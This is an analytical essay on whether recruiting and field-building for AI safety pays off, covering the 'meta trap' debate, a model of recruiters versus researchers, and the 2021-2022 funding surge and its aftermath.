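He was less worried than Wildeford about complete failure, since a meta organisation usually helps many groups and they are unlikely to all fail. If 50 student groups each have a 24% chance of success, about 12 should succeed, and the chance that all 50 fail is about one in a million if their outcomes are independent. But if one employee finds the mentors for all 50 and has a 30% chance of doing it badly, there is a 30% chance that every group fails. The average number of successes is still 12, so the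 difference matters mainly to someone who cannot accept a large risk of total failure.

Shah worried more about exaggeration. If each organisation in a chain overestimates its effect, the estimate for the one at the top may be far too high. Targets can cause similar trouble. A team that supports student groups might track the number of large groups, so the groups hold big speaker events and count everyone who comes as a member. The groups might track pledges to give to charity, so they offer free food, then press people to sign, and many signers soon drop out. Shah didn't believe things were that bad, but he could believe a milder version.

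Shah worried most that the next dollar spent would do much less than the average one. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, reported raising $104 for every dollar it spent, or $6 on pessimistic assumptions. Shah would not have been surprised if, on the pessimistic assumptions, the next dollar it spent raised less than a dollar.

A reply from 80,000 Hours gave an example of returns that weren't falling. Its average cost per significant change in someone's career plans was about £300 that year, down from £1,667 in the figures Shah had used. Extra workshops cost about the same per change as the average. Looking back in 2021, Shah thought rising returns were more likely than falling ones, though he found this less clear than his critics had suggested.

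He also pointed out that several organisations can each claim full credit for the same person. AI safety programmes can do this too. Todd answered that asking people what influenced them can undercount credit as well as double-count it. Suppose a workshop raises Bob's chance of signing a pledge from 80% to 90%, and a talk by another group then persuades him. The workshop's organisers get no credit, although the talk alone would not have been enough. Shah objected that Todd had chosen a very small effect. When someone signs at the workshop, its organisers count the whole pledge, and the student group that introduced that person to the idea probably counts much of it too. Shah conceded that he could not tell which error was larger without data.

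Organisations also tend to leave out the time that other people give them. One project to start student groups reported benefits of $187 to $1,270 per hour of staff time, but had not counted the 20 or so hours that others would have to put into each group. Shah calculated that including them lowered the range to $167–$890. After allowing for other optimistic assumptions, he thought about $200 an hour was realistic, which made the project only just worthwhile on these figures. Todd suggested that the extra time came mostly out of leisure. Shah strongly disagreed, and a leader of the group at Berkeley said they would otherwise have taken another class, found a paid job or done research.

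The last of his traps was that counterfactual effects are harder to assess for meta work. Effective altruism would have spread by word of mouth without any of these organisations, but nobody knew how far. He noted that this only becomes a trap if recruiters tend to assume that little would have happened without them. He thought it was less of a problem for global health charities, because randomised trials can test what they do. One commenter disagreed, because a trial of malaria nets can't show whether another donor would have paid for them.

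Someone else suggested two more ways that meta work could be a trap. It may teach a movement less than direct work does, because people take longer to see whether they are succeeding, and it may not build the most valuable skills and contacts, which may be specific to one field. In ten years, effective altruism might prefer members who had spent the decade becoming biologists, lawyers and computer scientists to members who had spent it recruiting.

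These are all things that could go wrong. When Shah reviewed his post five years later, he said its biggest weakness was that he had not shown any of the traps happening in practice.

### First-level and second-level meta work

Todd thought Wildeford's arguments mainly concerned what Todd called second-level meta work, which promotes effective altruism in general in the hope that new members will find good projects. First-level meta work promotes something specific, such as a charity or a career working on a particular problem. By Todd's account, most meta work in 2015 was first-level, so the part that should worry Wildeford was well below 5%.

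He said much the same about most of Shah's traps. Shah largely agreed, but thought that people raising money for specific charities could still face some of them, including long chains, poor returns on the next dollar and uncertainty about what would have happened anyway.

Some organisations are hard to classify. Todd saw 80,000 Hours as the GiveWell of careers and found it odd to call only one of them meta. Shah agreed about 80,000 Hours' research, but said it also had workshops, a newsletter, a book and advertising, while GiveWell did little of that kind.

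Recruiting for AI safety is mostly first-level. BlueDot Impact's courses and MATS's fellowships prepare people to work on one problem, whereas a general effective altruism group leaves its members to choose among AI, malaria and factory farming. The field has been moving away from general recruiting. According to MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), AI safety groups are often displacing effective altruism groups at universities.

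But recruiters who promote a specific problem can still be many steps from a result. A donor who pays an organisation to train the leaders of AI safety student groups is about as far from a finished piece of research as Wildeford's donor was from a malaria net. Shah said in 2021 that if he were rewriting his post, he would drop the word "meta" and ask which traps apply to which properties of the work, such as a long chain of steps or several organisations pursuing the same outcome.

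### Which traps still apply to AI safety?

The number of steps between field-building and useful work varies greatly. MATS fellows do research during the programme. A beginner on an introductory course has to finish it, find a fellowship or job, stay in the field and then do something useful.

Recruiting is less likely to succeed than direct research only because it adds steps, since both plans depend on research that can fail. Suppose a piece of research has a 70% chance of being correct, and a 70% chance of influencing an AI developer if it is. Suppose also that a recruit has a 70% chance of joining the field and a 70% chance of staying. The recruiter's plan then works 24% of the time, while her own research would work 49% of the time, so recruiting has to multiply her effect by about two to break even.

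Uncertainty about what would have happened anyway is also a weaker objection to meta work in AI safety. In 2015 the alternative to meta work was often buying malaria nets, which were backed by trials. In AI safety the alternative is direct research, whose effect on the chance of catastrophe nobody can measure, and a researcher seldom knows whether someone else would soon have found the same result.

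Indecision is a more serious problem. AI safety recruiters have chosen a cause, but they can still avoid deciding which research matters, and that judgement could greatly change the Center for AI Safety's estimates. In the discussion of Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders*, the critic who thought MATS had dropped mentors working on the real problems said that deferring to a committee makes it easy to shirk responsibility. But a commenter on Shah's post argued that meta work suits people who are unsure what matters, because it creates resources that can go wherever they prove most useful. This is reasonable for a recruiter, provided that somebody later decides which research matters, which won't happen if recruits, mentors and committees all defer to one another.

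The worry that recruiters learn less than researchers also applies to AI safety. Habryka thinks MATS's biggest problem is that almost none of its staff are great researchers or even attempt the work they are trying to encourage, which makes the programme harder to steer. Kidd thinks people can start useful field-building organisations without research skills. MATS can rely on its mentors' judgement, but someone still has to choose the mentors.

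Recruiters also still use other people's time without counting it. Shah wrote in 2021 that people trying to bring more researchers into AI safety often asked him for an hour or two, and he doubted that they counted this time in their cost-effectiveness estimates. If a programme takes two hours from each of 40 researchers, it uses two working weeks of research time that nobody budgeted for.

None of this means that AI safety is in the trap. A movement in the trap would keep growing without getting more done, but the number of AI safety papers has grown much faster than the number of people in the field, and most MATS alumni do safety work. Someone who considers most of those papers useless could still say that the field has grown without helping, but that complaint is about the quality of direct research and doesn't show that recruiting has crowded it out.

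Nobody seems to have published the share of AI safety money that goes to field-building, so Todd's test is hard to repeat. A commenter in *All of Chris Leong's Comments + Replies* believed that MATS had recently received a grant of over $30 million. That would be about 7.5% of the roughly $400 million that Coefficient Giving granted for AI safety in 2025, although the grant may cover several years. Field-building's total share is probably higher than the 5% Todd estimated for effective altruism, and could well be within the 10 to 20% he thought ideal.

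### Did people learn the lesson too well?

In 2025 a commenter on Kidd's post suggested that people now undervalue field-building because effective altruists had been "overupdating on The Meta Trap". The commenter appreciated Wildeford's points about long chains and about good work attracting people, but thought his fear of recruiters who only recruit had aged worst. The commenter may be wrong that people undervalue field-building, or wrong about the reason.

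Kidd reports that mentor applications to MATS are growing 2.2-fold a year and fellow applications 1.8-fold, while the number of working researchers is growing only 1.25-fold. Over three years, those rates would multiply mentor applications by nearly 11 and fellow applications by almost six, but only roughly double the number of researchers. The field needs more training programmes if the gap comes from a lack of training places, but if it comes from a lack of jobs, more programmes would mostly produce graduates who can't find work in the field. Kidd acknowledges that he has a stake in the matter and that he gives little evidence for many of his claims.

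Hiring difficulties are better evidence. IAPS, for example, had trouble finding someone to help run its fellowship. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research commented on Kidd's post that many people in AI safety undervalue work that multiplies other people's efforts. He thinks this makes MATS less prestigious and gives it more trouble hiring than he would like. He has less reason than Kidd to exaggerate the problem, since his own organisation does research.

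Funders may not share this attitude. The participant who mentioned the $30 million grant assumed that funders could not give money away fast enough for some kinds of field-building. So the shortage may be of people willing to do the work, which a larger budget would not directly fix.

The evidence that the meta trap is to blame is much weaker. Wildeford's post clearly discouraged some donors in 2015. But Shah wrote in 2021 that he still met people in meta work who knew the arguments for meta work better than the arguments against it, and never the reverse. Funders then spent heavily on community building in 2021 and 2022, which seems unlikely if they had taken Wildeford's warning too seriously.

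Kidd has other explanations. He says the founders of effective altruism were largely academics and individual contributors in technology, and they created a culture where people admire original research more than building organisations. He also mentions an influential 2022 memo, which argued that mass recruitment would dilute the quality of the field. That argument doesn't depend on doubts about long chains.

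Organisations that hire for both research and field-building could test fairly easily whether people undervalue field-building. They could record how many qualified people apply for each kind of job at similar pay, and ask those who turn down field-building jobs why. A lasting shortage of candidates for those jobs would suggest that people undervalue the work. If most of those who declined said they wanted to be closer to the results, the meta trap might be part of the reason. If they mentioned status or a preference for research, it probably isn't. If new programmes opened and a growing share of their graduates could not find work in AI safety, the case for more field-building would weaken, whether or not people undervalue it.

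## Do recruiters mainly produce more recruiters?

If the multiplier argument persuades a researcher to recruit instead of doing research, it should also persuade the people she recruits and the people they recruit, and no research will get done if everyone acts on it.

Someone new to the field may reason that bringing in two people like herself would double her impact. One researcher, writing in 2026 about how field-builders go wrong, calls this the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" (EA is effective altruism). He thinks it is essentially true but stops working if everyone follows it. He separately argues that field-builders should try research first.

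An earlier proposal recommended such a chain to grow AI safety exponentially. It called for "mentoring newcomers to mentor newcomers to mentor newcomers", especially people from capabilities research, until most AI research was about safety or researchers had worked out how to align AI with human goals. A critic replied that over 10,000 people had attended a single machine-learning conference in 2019, that talking to every AI researcher and engineer individually would take at least hundreds of thousands of hours, and that AI safety had no room for many of them. The proposer had himself heard of keen newcomers who waited a long time for a mentor.

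The pyramid worry is about people who recruit instead of doing research, but a chain of mentors can do both. Professors train doctoral students, some of whom become professors, and all of them do research along the way. Similarly, MATS alumni founded Apollo Research, and people from Apollo now mentor new MATS fellows.

### How this differs from a fraudulent pyramid scheme

In a pyramid scheme, people pay to join and get their money back only by signing up others. The scheme sells little or nothing of value. Each round has to be bigger than the one before, so the scheme soon runs out of new recruits, and those who joined last lose their money.

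Unlike the organizers of a pyramid scheme, AI safety recruiters don't make their money from their recruits. BlueDot Impact's courses are free, and MATS pays its fellows. The last people to join can also be the most useful, because a chain of recruiters is meant to end in people who do research. But two similarities remain: the supply of suitable people is limited, and those who join late may spend months preparing for jobs they can't get.

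### How many recruits should recruit?

A simple model shows when it helps to recruit recruiters. Suppose a recruiter brings in *m* people who would not otherwise have joined. A share *s* of them become recruiters, and the rest do research. Each new recruiter then brings in *m* more people, who divide in the same way. After two rounds:

researchers = m(1 − s)(1 + ms)

The first round produces m(1 − s) researchers and ms recruiters, and each of those recruiters adds another m(1 − s) researchers. The table shows the totals for an illustrative case in which every recruiter brings in three people.

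| Share who become recruiters | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 20% | 2.4 | 3.84 | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.75 | 7.1 | 12.2 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 2.04 | 5.5 | 13.8 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With two rounds, the best share is a third, which gives four researchers, and a share of 80% is worse than having no new recruiters. With four rounds, 80% does better than any other share in the table. So the right amount of recruiting depends on how many rounds there is time for, which depends partly on how soon powerful AI arrives.

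People can also change jobs. If all three of the first recruits become recruiters, and all nine of the people they bring in do research, two rounds produce nine researchers instead of four. If the three recruiters then switch to research, there are twelve. It would be best for everyone to recruit at first and do research later, but they would have to know when to stop recruiting. Jeff Kaufman has questioned whether a movement built for growth can turn to helping, and the same doubt applies to this plan.

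The most questionable assumption is that later recruiters do as well as the first. They may do much worse, because the easiest recruits usually come first. If second-round recruiters bring in only 1.5 people each, the best share falls to a sixth, and the total is 3.1 researchers, barely more than the three the first recruiter could have produced alone. If they bring in one person each, any recruiting by recruits reduces the total. Leaving aside differences in ability and the time recruiting takes, a recruit should become a recruiter only if she would bring in more than one researcher who would not have come otherwise.

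### What recruits go on to do

The Pathfinder Fellowship trains people to recruit by giving money and mentoring to students who run AI safety groups at universities. Kairos, a field-building nonprofit, announced in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* that it was taking over this support from Open Philanthropy. 80,000 Hours reports that most participants have so far gone on to pursue research roles, although their experience suits them to field-building. If recruiters mainly produced more recruiters, that pattern should be obvious in a programme like this.

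Kairos and Constellation wrote in a joint post from April 2026 that the vast majority of Pathfinder fellows still intend to pursue research careers. They estimated that Pathfinder, together with a few field-building places on Constellation's fellowship, leads to 5 to 10 field-building hires a year. Kairos (2026) reports that Pathfinder has grown from 15 organisers a semester to over 100. If about 50 of them leave university each year, at most 10 to 20% of those leavers become professional field-builders. Both organisations were launching a programme to train more field-builders, so they had some reason to stress how few there were, but they also know these students better than anyone else.

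Many of the students seem to recruit first and do research later, which is the better order according to the model. GabeM, a student organiser, had heard student groups defended on the grounds that promising students are well placed to recruit while they are at university, and that many or most of them move on to training and direct work when they graduate. GabeM asked whether anyone had seen this happen, and the Pathfinder fellows suggest that it does. The drawback is that a group loses its leaders every year or two. 80,000 Hours warns that university groups easily fall apart without strong organisers, so some recruits have to recruit for a while just to keep the group going.

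Some recruits do become career recruiters. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal collected the career histories of nine people whose work she considers high-impact, and at least three of them work in field-building or have done so. Ryan Kidd took part in the MATS pilot, sent an organiser a document on how he would improve the programme, and has co-led it since late 2022. Rachel Weinberg spent a semester studying AI safety, decided that research was not for her, and later founded The Curve, a conference. The third makes videos for 80,000 Hours. But another of the nine ran Harvard's AI safety group and then went to OpenAI. Three in nine is probably well above the true share, since Bergal chose the nine herself.

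Across the whole field, recruiters' share looks closer to a tenth. Kairos and Constellation count a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in non-research roles, which include communications and operations as well as field-building. In McAleese's incomplete list in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, MATS, Constellation and LISA have 48 of the 604 active technical staff, or 8%, though some of the 48 may do research. These figures are crude, but there would have to be several times as many recruiters for them to outnumber researchers.

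Field-building's share of the money is much larger. Bergal writes that her team at Coefficient Giving gave away over $150 million in 2025, mostly for work on AI. Coefficient Giving made roughly $400 million in AI safety grants that year, so field-building may have received about a third of them. That is well above the 10 to 20% that Todd thought ideal for effective altruism, and more than the reported grant to MATS alone would suggest.

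Field-building's share of the people may differ from its third of the money, because these grants also pay for fellows' stipends, housing and computing while they do research. AI companies, universities and governments also pay many researchers, whereas field-builders depend heavily on philanthropy. The figure is still the right starting point for applying Todd's test to AI safety.

Few recruits become recruiters, partly because research has a clearer career path. A beginner can move from a course to a coding bootcamp, a part-time research programme and a full-time fellowship, then apply for junior jobs. Kairos and Constellation say that would-be field-builders typically run a good student group and hope somebody hires them. 80,000 Hours adds that the median technical job pays more, and that it is easier to move from direct work into field-building than the other way round. Research also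 has higher status, as Kidd complains in *AI safety undervalues founders*.

Kairos reports that MATS has since opened a track for founders and field-builders, and that many more people are leaving research for generalist work. The share of recruits who become recruiters will probably rise from its present low level. In the model, that would increase the amount of research as long as each new recruiter still brought in more than one extra researcher.

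### When recruits outnumber jobs

The model assumes that everyone who wants to do research can find a place to do it. In 2022, when many organisers of university effective altruism groups were considering turning them into AI safety groups, one writer objected that fewer than 1% of members would ever get a job in the field. Recent hiring rounds for technical researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research had attracted about 100 applicants per position, most of them underqualified. It would be hard to sustain a community around a cause that almost none of its members could work on, and much of the organisers' time would be wasted.

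The writer preferred narrower recruiting, which would prepare a few people for specific jobs, and expected it to need fewer recruiters. The writer allowed that AI safety might be valuable enough to justify 10 or even 100 recruiters for each opening, but found it hard to see why the field needed many non-technical recruiters if the real problem was that applicants lacked qualifications. The arithmetic supports this doubt, because with ten recruiters for every opening, the average recruiter can fill at most a tenth of a job, far below the one extra researcher that would justify giving up research.

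The figure of 1% is much weaker. A hundred applicants for each place would mean a 1% chance of a job only if everybody applied once. If each person applied for 20 such jobs, one in five could get one. An organiser at Georgia Tech also pointed out that the companies' advertisements listed few firm requirements, which encouraged people to apply even if they were unlikely to be hired. General AI clubs thrive at universities even though good AI jobs are hard to get, and the Georgia Tech group, founded the year before, already had more than 35 people in its AI safety reading programme. The writer replied that clubs could leave this work to shared programmes, which together could do most of what a local club did, and more, with far less of the organisers' time. These programmes were the introductory course that BlueDot's founders were then running from Cambridge, a guides programme from the Global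 Challenges Project, and skill-building workshops for students from several universities.

The general worry about numbers looks more serious now than in 2022. If the field has about 2,000 people and grows by 25% a year, it adds 500 people a year. Kairos and Constellation expect research fellowships alone to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. The gap is smaller than it looks, because some fellows are still students, some already have jobs, and some are counted more than once. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that of 647 people who had done one of nine advanced fellowships, 72 (11%) went on to do another.

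Clay also estimated that about 80% of these alumni were still working in AI safety. That is probably too high, since Clay judged quickly what counted as AI safety and could include only people who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn. But even a somewhat lower figure would suggest that most people who reach an advanced fellowship find work in the field afterwards. The shortage of openings seems to be worst earlier, for people who have finished an introductory course and can't get into a research programme. Kairos received 6,000 applications for the latest round of SPAR, its part-time research programme, and expected to accept well over 500 people. Six months earlier, it had received 2,400 applications.

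### People stranded between courses and jobs

The researcher who complained about the pyramid argument had seen this happen. About three years earlier, he had met people who finished BlueDot's course and then found it very hard to move on to MATS or a similar programme. Some had believed that taking enough courses in a row would make them AI safety researchers, and a couple of them gave up on the field when they found out how much harder it was. In 2026 he heard from people who had just finished introductory programmes, and he thought the problem remained.

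It also affects people with long careers behind them. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. It reports that most of the professionals had spent hundreds of hours on courses, applications and conferences, and at least three had left stable, well-paid jobs. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. One employer received 670 applications for a single position, yet interviewees described jobs that stayed empty for months.

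MATS has an explanation for how both can be true. In late 2025 it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that organisations had too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they hired only people who needed little supervision. To judge candidates, they relied most on having worked with them or on a reference from a trusted colleague. An introductory course can teach someone the arguments and the main research topics, but it seldom gives her such a reference. If she also can't get a fellowship, more courses won't help her much.

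Employers gain from having more applicants to choose from, but the gain is small if the extra applicants are easily replaceable, and most of the burden falls on the people who aren't hired. Suppose ten people each spend 300 hours trying to enter the field and one succeeds. The other nine have spent 2,700 hours between them, or about a year and a half of full-time work. The formula for researcher-years doesn't count these hours because none of them would have gone to safety research. If the person who succeeds does five years of good work, the effort may still have been worthwhile overall, though the other nine could reasonably think it wasn't.

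Nobody seems to know how many people are stranded. Many of the BlueDot alumni without safety jobs were presumably just curious, still studying or happy in another career. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, by a university organiser who spent the summer of 2026 at Constellation, points out that programmes count applications, completions and placements but focus much less on what happens later. Someone who gets a job and burns out within six months still counts as a success. The organiser knew students who treated running their AI safety group as a full-time job and did the bare minimum to stay enrolled, and others who had dropped out.

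Programmes can at least be honest about the odds. In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a commenter said that Kairos had tried to word its decision emails so that people better suited to other work would consider that work instead, without putting off good candidates who might read too much into one rejection. This is hard to do in a single email and would be easier if courses gave people a realistic idea of their chances before they applied.

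## What did the 2021 to 2022 surge in community building return?

In 2021 and 2022, funders tried recruiting on a much larger scale than before. They called it community building, and it brought people into effective altruism generally as well as AI safety. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) and the Future Fund, which spent money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

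### Who paid, and for what

Claire Zabel led the Open Philanthropy team that did most of this grantmaking. Her early 2022 *Update from Open Philanthropy’s Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* put the team's commitments at about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021. The team had already committed more than $65 million in 2022, and she hoped to double its giving several more times.

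The Future Fund opened in late February 2022 and spent even faster. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead et al., 2022) reports 262 grants and investments by the end of June, worth about $132 million, including $34 million for effective altruism and $20 million for AI. The fund also gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars to distribute, and it usually approved their choices within 72 hours.

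A later tally of community-building grants from all known funders comes to $20 million in 2020, $51 million in 2021 and $141 million in 2022. These figures are probably too low, because the tally includes only $34 million from Zabel's team for 2021, a little over half of what she reported. Commitments that covered several years may explain some of that gap.

The table adds up what the two funders gave some of the main recipients in 2022. The Future Fund's share covers only the grants it had announced by June.

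| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for Effective Altruism | Conferences, student groups and websites | $14 million |
| Atlas Fellowship | Scholarships and a summer programme for secondary-school students | $11.8 million |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | Shared office in Harvard Square | $8.9 million |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | LessWrong, events and offices | $6.5 million |
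| MATS | Research fellowships | $5.1 million |
| University Organizer Fellowship | Pay for student organisers | $3.1 million |
| BlueDot Impact | Courses | $2 million |
| ML Safety Scholars | Nine-week summer course for up to 100 students | up to $0.5 million |

Open Philanthropy gave Atlas another $2 million in 2023. It funded MATS, one of the period's best-known successes, from its AI risk budget rather than Zabel's, so a strict count of community-building grants could leave MATS out.

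Some of the period's other programmes were short. Impact Generator was a series of small workshops in the San Francisco Bay Area on global catastrophic risks, and Icecone was a workshop in Berkeley about AI risk. Redwood Research ran two bootcamps, MLAB on machine learning and REMIX on mechanistic interpretability.

With so much money available, Zabel's team spent less time checking grants. People doing useful work had told the team that its grantees helped them get into that work, so she expected most similar grants to be good enough and thought more checking would rarely change a decision. The team also began to favour spending that took little of anyone's time, such as scholarships, even if it achieved less per dollar. This was sensible when people were scarcer than money, but it left less evidence about what each dollar achieved.

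### What critics warned about in 2022

Funders also had doubts. Zabel worried that impressive numbers would lead her team to favour projects that reached many people over careful work with a few exceptional ones. Beckstead and colleagues said they wanted effective altruists to propose work that was "less meta and more object-level".

Theo Hawking's *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* gave the fullest warning. Nash (2022) listed it among the month's top links in *Monthly Overload of EA*. Hawking thought student groups were driving away the people effective altruism most needed. Organisers had learned to count "highly engaged" members, so they concentrated on whoever was easiest to convince. Some read introductory talks from a script and recorded details of private conversations in a database without asking. Others took charge of a group only a few months after first hearing about effective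 altruism.

Hawking imagined two students at their first session. Alice has heard plenty of persuasive people and disputes the assumptions. The organisers thank her without answering her objections and carry on as if she had agreed, so she leaves. Bob arrives feeling aimless, finds the arguments thrilling and stays. An organiser who needs ten new members by summer will spend her time on Bob. If every group does this, the movement gradually loses the people who are best at noticing its mistakes.

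This had happened to one of Hawking's friends, but nobody knew how common it was. A community builder in Cambridge reported overhearing about ten groups of three students call effective altruism a cult after they left its stall at a freshers' fair. Those students were 1 or 2% of the people who passed. Another reader replied that it was just as easy to invent a sceptic who joins and a believer who goes to a different stall.

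Hawking conceded that the usual approach made more sense for AI safety, where one person working on the problem may be worth more than a hundred machine-learning researchers who only think it is important. But research also needs people who argue back. If the surge put off many of them, that harm would not show up in a survey of people who stayed.

### What the collapse of FTX ended

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and its Future Fund stopped making grants. Some organisations left the fund's money unspent because FTX's creditors might reclaim it, so some of the grant money may never have paid for anything.

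Open Philanthropy also had less to spend. Its available assets lost almost half their value during 2022, as Berger reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, although it still made more grants that year than ever before and set up a programme for organisations that had lost Future Fund money. In November it paused most new commitments to projects meant to protect the long-term future, including AI safety. When it lifted the pause two months later, it set a higher standard for grants. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, Karnofsky (2023) cited the fall in Meta's share price, among other reasons, and said that more projects were now competing for the money.

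Berlin's effective altruism group, which had hundreds of engaged members, lost the chance to hire a paid community manager when the funding fell through after a hiring round had identified top candidates. The Centre for Effective Altruism said it had never guaranteed the funding. It thought the money might do more good in a country with no paid organisers, since Germany already had some.

Spending on field-building fell but stayed above its earlier level. Open Philanthropy's grants for this work in 2023 were still about twice those of 2021. In 2025, Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving gave away over $150 million, more than the tally's total for all funders in 2022.

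### Why Lightcone closed its offices

Lightcone Infrastructure opened shared offices in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on AI risk and related problems. In January 2023, Oliver Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace told the people who worked there that the offices would close in March. They published their reasons in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023).

The offices do not seem to have closed because they cost too much. Rent, food and contractors came to about $110,000 a month, or around $4,000 over the 20 months for each of the 500 to 600 people who used the space, including guests. In the discussion afterwards, a reader put the running costs at $3 million for 2022 alone, which would roughly double the cost per person. Even that would be cheap if the offices had helped many of those people do useful work.

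Habryka was no longer sure that they had. He had assumed that effective altruists and AI safety researchers were roughly on track to solve important problems, so giving them more resources would help. He began to doubt this before FTX failed, and much more afterwards. He thought the dishonesty at FTX was an extreme case of something common in the movement. He suspected that much alignment research was hard to distinguish from capabilities research, and that many people chose projects to make the field look respectable. He also thought the offices had strengthened a social hierarchy. He had given in to pressure to exclude interesting but slightly awkward people, and said this was probably a terrible mistake.

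Pace shared some of these worries and had more practical ones. Few new collaborations had started in the offices, except between people who already knew each other well. He saw more newcomers who seemed to want an interesting, well-paid job among pleasant people. One person he interviewed often couldn't tell whether a newcomer was curious about a piece of research or trying to learn what the movement rewarded. Pace also thought MATS should have run a four-day workshop first and then invested in a smaller number of the best people, instead of bringing so many to Berkeley for two and a half months.

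These judgements come from two people who had seen the surge from inside and were giving up a project they had built, but neither measured what the offices' users achieved. Habryka suspected he might partly be rationalising his dislike of a community that had become more professional, and he thought he would probably return to this kind of work one day. Before announcing the closure, Pace interviewed the leaders of three organisations based in the offices and 13 other people, and came away more hopeful because he learned of benefits he hadn't known about.

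Their argument matters because it concerns whether the surge did good or harm, which cost per recruit doesn't measure. Anyone who agrees with Habryka about the field should count many of the surge's successes as losses, but a reader can accept Pace's practical complaints without sharing Habryka's view.

### Why the 2023 survey undercounts these programmes

In Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, 329 people listed the four biggest influences on their careers. Few named a programme that began during the surge. Bergal reports seven mentions for Redwood's two bootcamps combined, seven for the FTX Future Fund, and six each for MATS and Atlas. About 2% of respondents named each of these, compared with 25% for university groups. Lightcone had 15 mentions, but 12 were for LessWrong, so hardly anyone seems to have listed its offices.

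A programme that helped many of its participants can still have a low percentage if few people had taken part. University groups had existed for years at many universities, while MATS had run only its first few cohorts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 people had finished a fellowship by then and 20,000 had attended a university group. Six mentions would be one for every ten fellows, and 82 mentions would be about one for every 240 group members.

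The survey also came too early for some participants. A 17-year-old who attended Atlas in the summer of 2022 had barely started university by then. This matters less for MATS and the bootcamps, because Bergal says many people start useful work within a year of first getting involved, and makes an exception only for secondary-school programmes. Six mentions is therefore surprisingly many for Atlas, which had only about 110 participants if the Center for AI Safety's cost model is right. Some of the mentions may have come from people who taught there.

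Much of the surge's money also went to existing organisations. If a 2022 grant paid a student organiser and a member of her group later joined the field, he would probably name the university group in the survey, or 80,000 Hours if it had advised him. Those two answers have the largest rows in the results, but the rows also include people who joined long before 2021. Some people may also have been reluctant to name FTX after the fraud became public. The surge probably did more than the rows for its new programmes suggest, but the survey can't show how much more.

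### What four careers show

Bergal also asked nine people whose work she admires how they came to do it. At least six had taken part in programmes or received grants from this period.

Max Nadeau is the clearest example of a workshop changing what someone did next. He had believed since secondary school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime, and had learned some practical machine learning at university. At an Impact Generator retreat he met Tao Lin, who offered him a job as a teaching assistant at Redwood's bootcamp and gave him three weeks to learn the material. Nadeau had expected to be in the Bay Area for three days but stayed six weeks. He then took a semester off for an internship at Redwood, where he got to know Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. By the time he graduated, she had offered him a job.

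Marius Hobbhahn had been preparing for much longer. In his first week at university in 2015, someone gave him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of advanced AI. He took a master's degree in machine learning and started a doctorate so that he could work on AI safety. In 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund paid him to do research on the side. He joined MATS in early 2023, around the time Pace was complaining about its selection. He concluded that nobody was testing AI systems for deception, and founded Apollo Research.

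Adam Kaufman had long thought that superintelligent AI would be frightening but did not expect it in his lifetime. He joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety students, made most of his close friends there, and became more worried as language models improved. In 2022 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to fund an office for Harvard's AI safety work. Ryan Kidd helped run an effective altruism group in Queensland during his physics doctorate. Two research organisations turned him down before he joined the MATS pilot. At Icecone he met Cotra, Buck Shlegeris and many of his future colleagues.

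These stories show that the programmes could work, and how. A retreat can introduce a student to someone with a job to offer, and the student can start work within weeks. The programmes also helped some of their teaching staff, who wouldn't appear in a list of participants. Nadeau got his start as a teaching assistant, and another of the nine taught at Atlas, where he met the person who later hired him to make videos for 80,000 Hours.

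Bergal's nine cases can't show how often the surge helped participants, because she chose people who had succeeded. She could probably have found nine such people whether it had helped one participant in ten or one in a thousand. She could have learned more by choosing nine names at random from the attendance lists of Icecone and the bootcamps.

All four men were also interested in AI risk before they reached the workshops and fellowships that shaped their careers. Kidd had already taken an introductory course and applied for research jobs, so he might well have found another way in. Hobbhahn had spent seven years preparing and would probably have done safety research without MATS, though he says Apollo wouldn't exist without it. BlueDot similarly found that most people from its 2022 course who later worked in the field had already wanted to. On this evidence, the surge's best results came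 much more from helping committed people find colleagues and jobs than from persuading strangers.

### The average dollar and the last dollar

MATS, Redwood's bootcamps, a few workshops and some strong university groups appear repeatedly in these accounts. The $5.1 million for MATS is less than 3% of the $192 million tallied for 2021 and 2022. If programmes like these produced most of the benefit, the surge could have been worthwhile overall even though much of the spending had little effect.

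Arb Research's evaluation of AI Safety Camp put the cost of a year of an existing researcher's work at $80,000. At that price, $192 million would have bought 2,400 researcher-years. Much of the money was for other causes. If half was for AI safety, the surge would have had to add about 1,200 researcher-years to match that, or 240 extra people working for five years each, before counting their salaries. That is about a third of the 700-person rise in McAleese's headcounts between 2022 and 2025. It is possible that the surge caused that much growth, but ChatGPT came out in the same month that FTX failed, and nobody has separated their effects.

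For MATS alone, the same calculation gives about 63 researcher-years. A research group with 20 staff does that much work in a little over three years. One organisation like Apollo could therefore justify the grants, if most of its staff would not have done equally good safety research elsewhere.

A funder deciding whether to spend more needs to know how much good the last dollar did, which was probably much less than the average. Zabel thought that the best tenth of her team's grants achieved at least ten times as much per dollar as the worst tenth. In January 2023, Open Philanthropy estimated that about 55% (range 40 to 70%) of its longtermist grantmaking over the previous 18 months would have met its new, higher standard. It stressed that the rest had not been bad grants. The estimate also covers research, so it isn't specific to community building.

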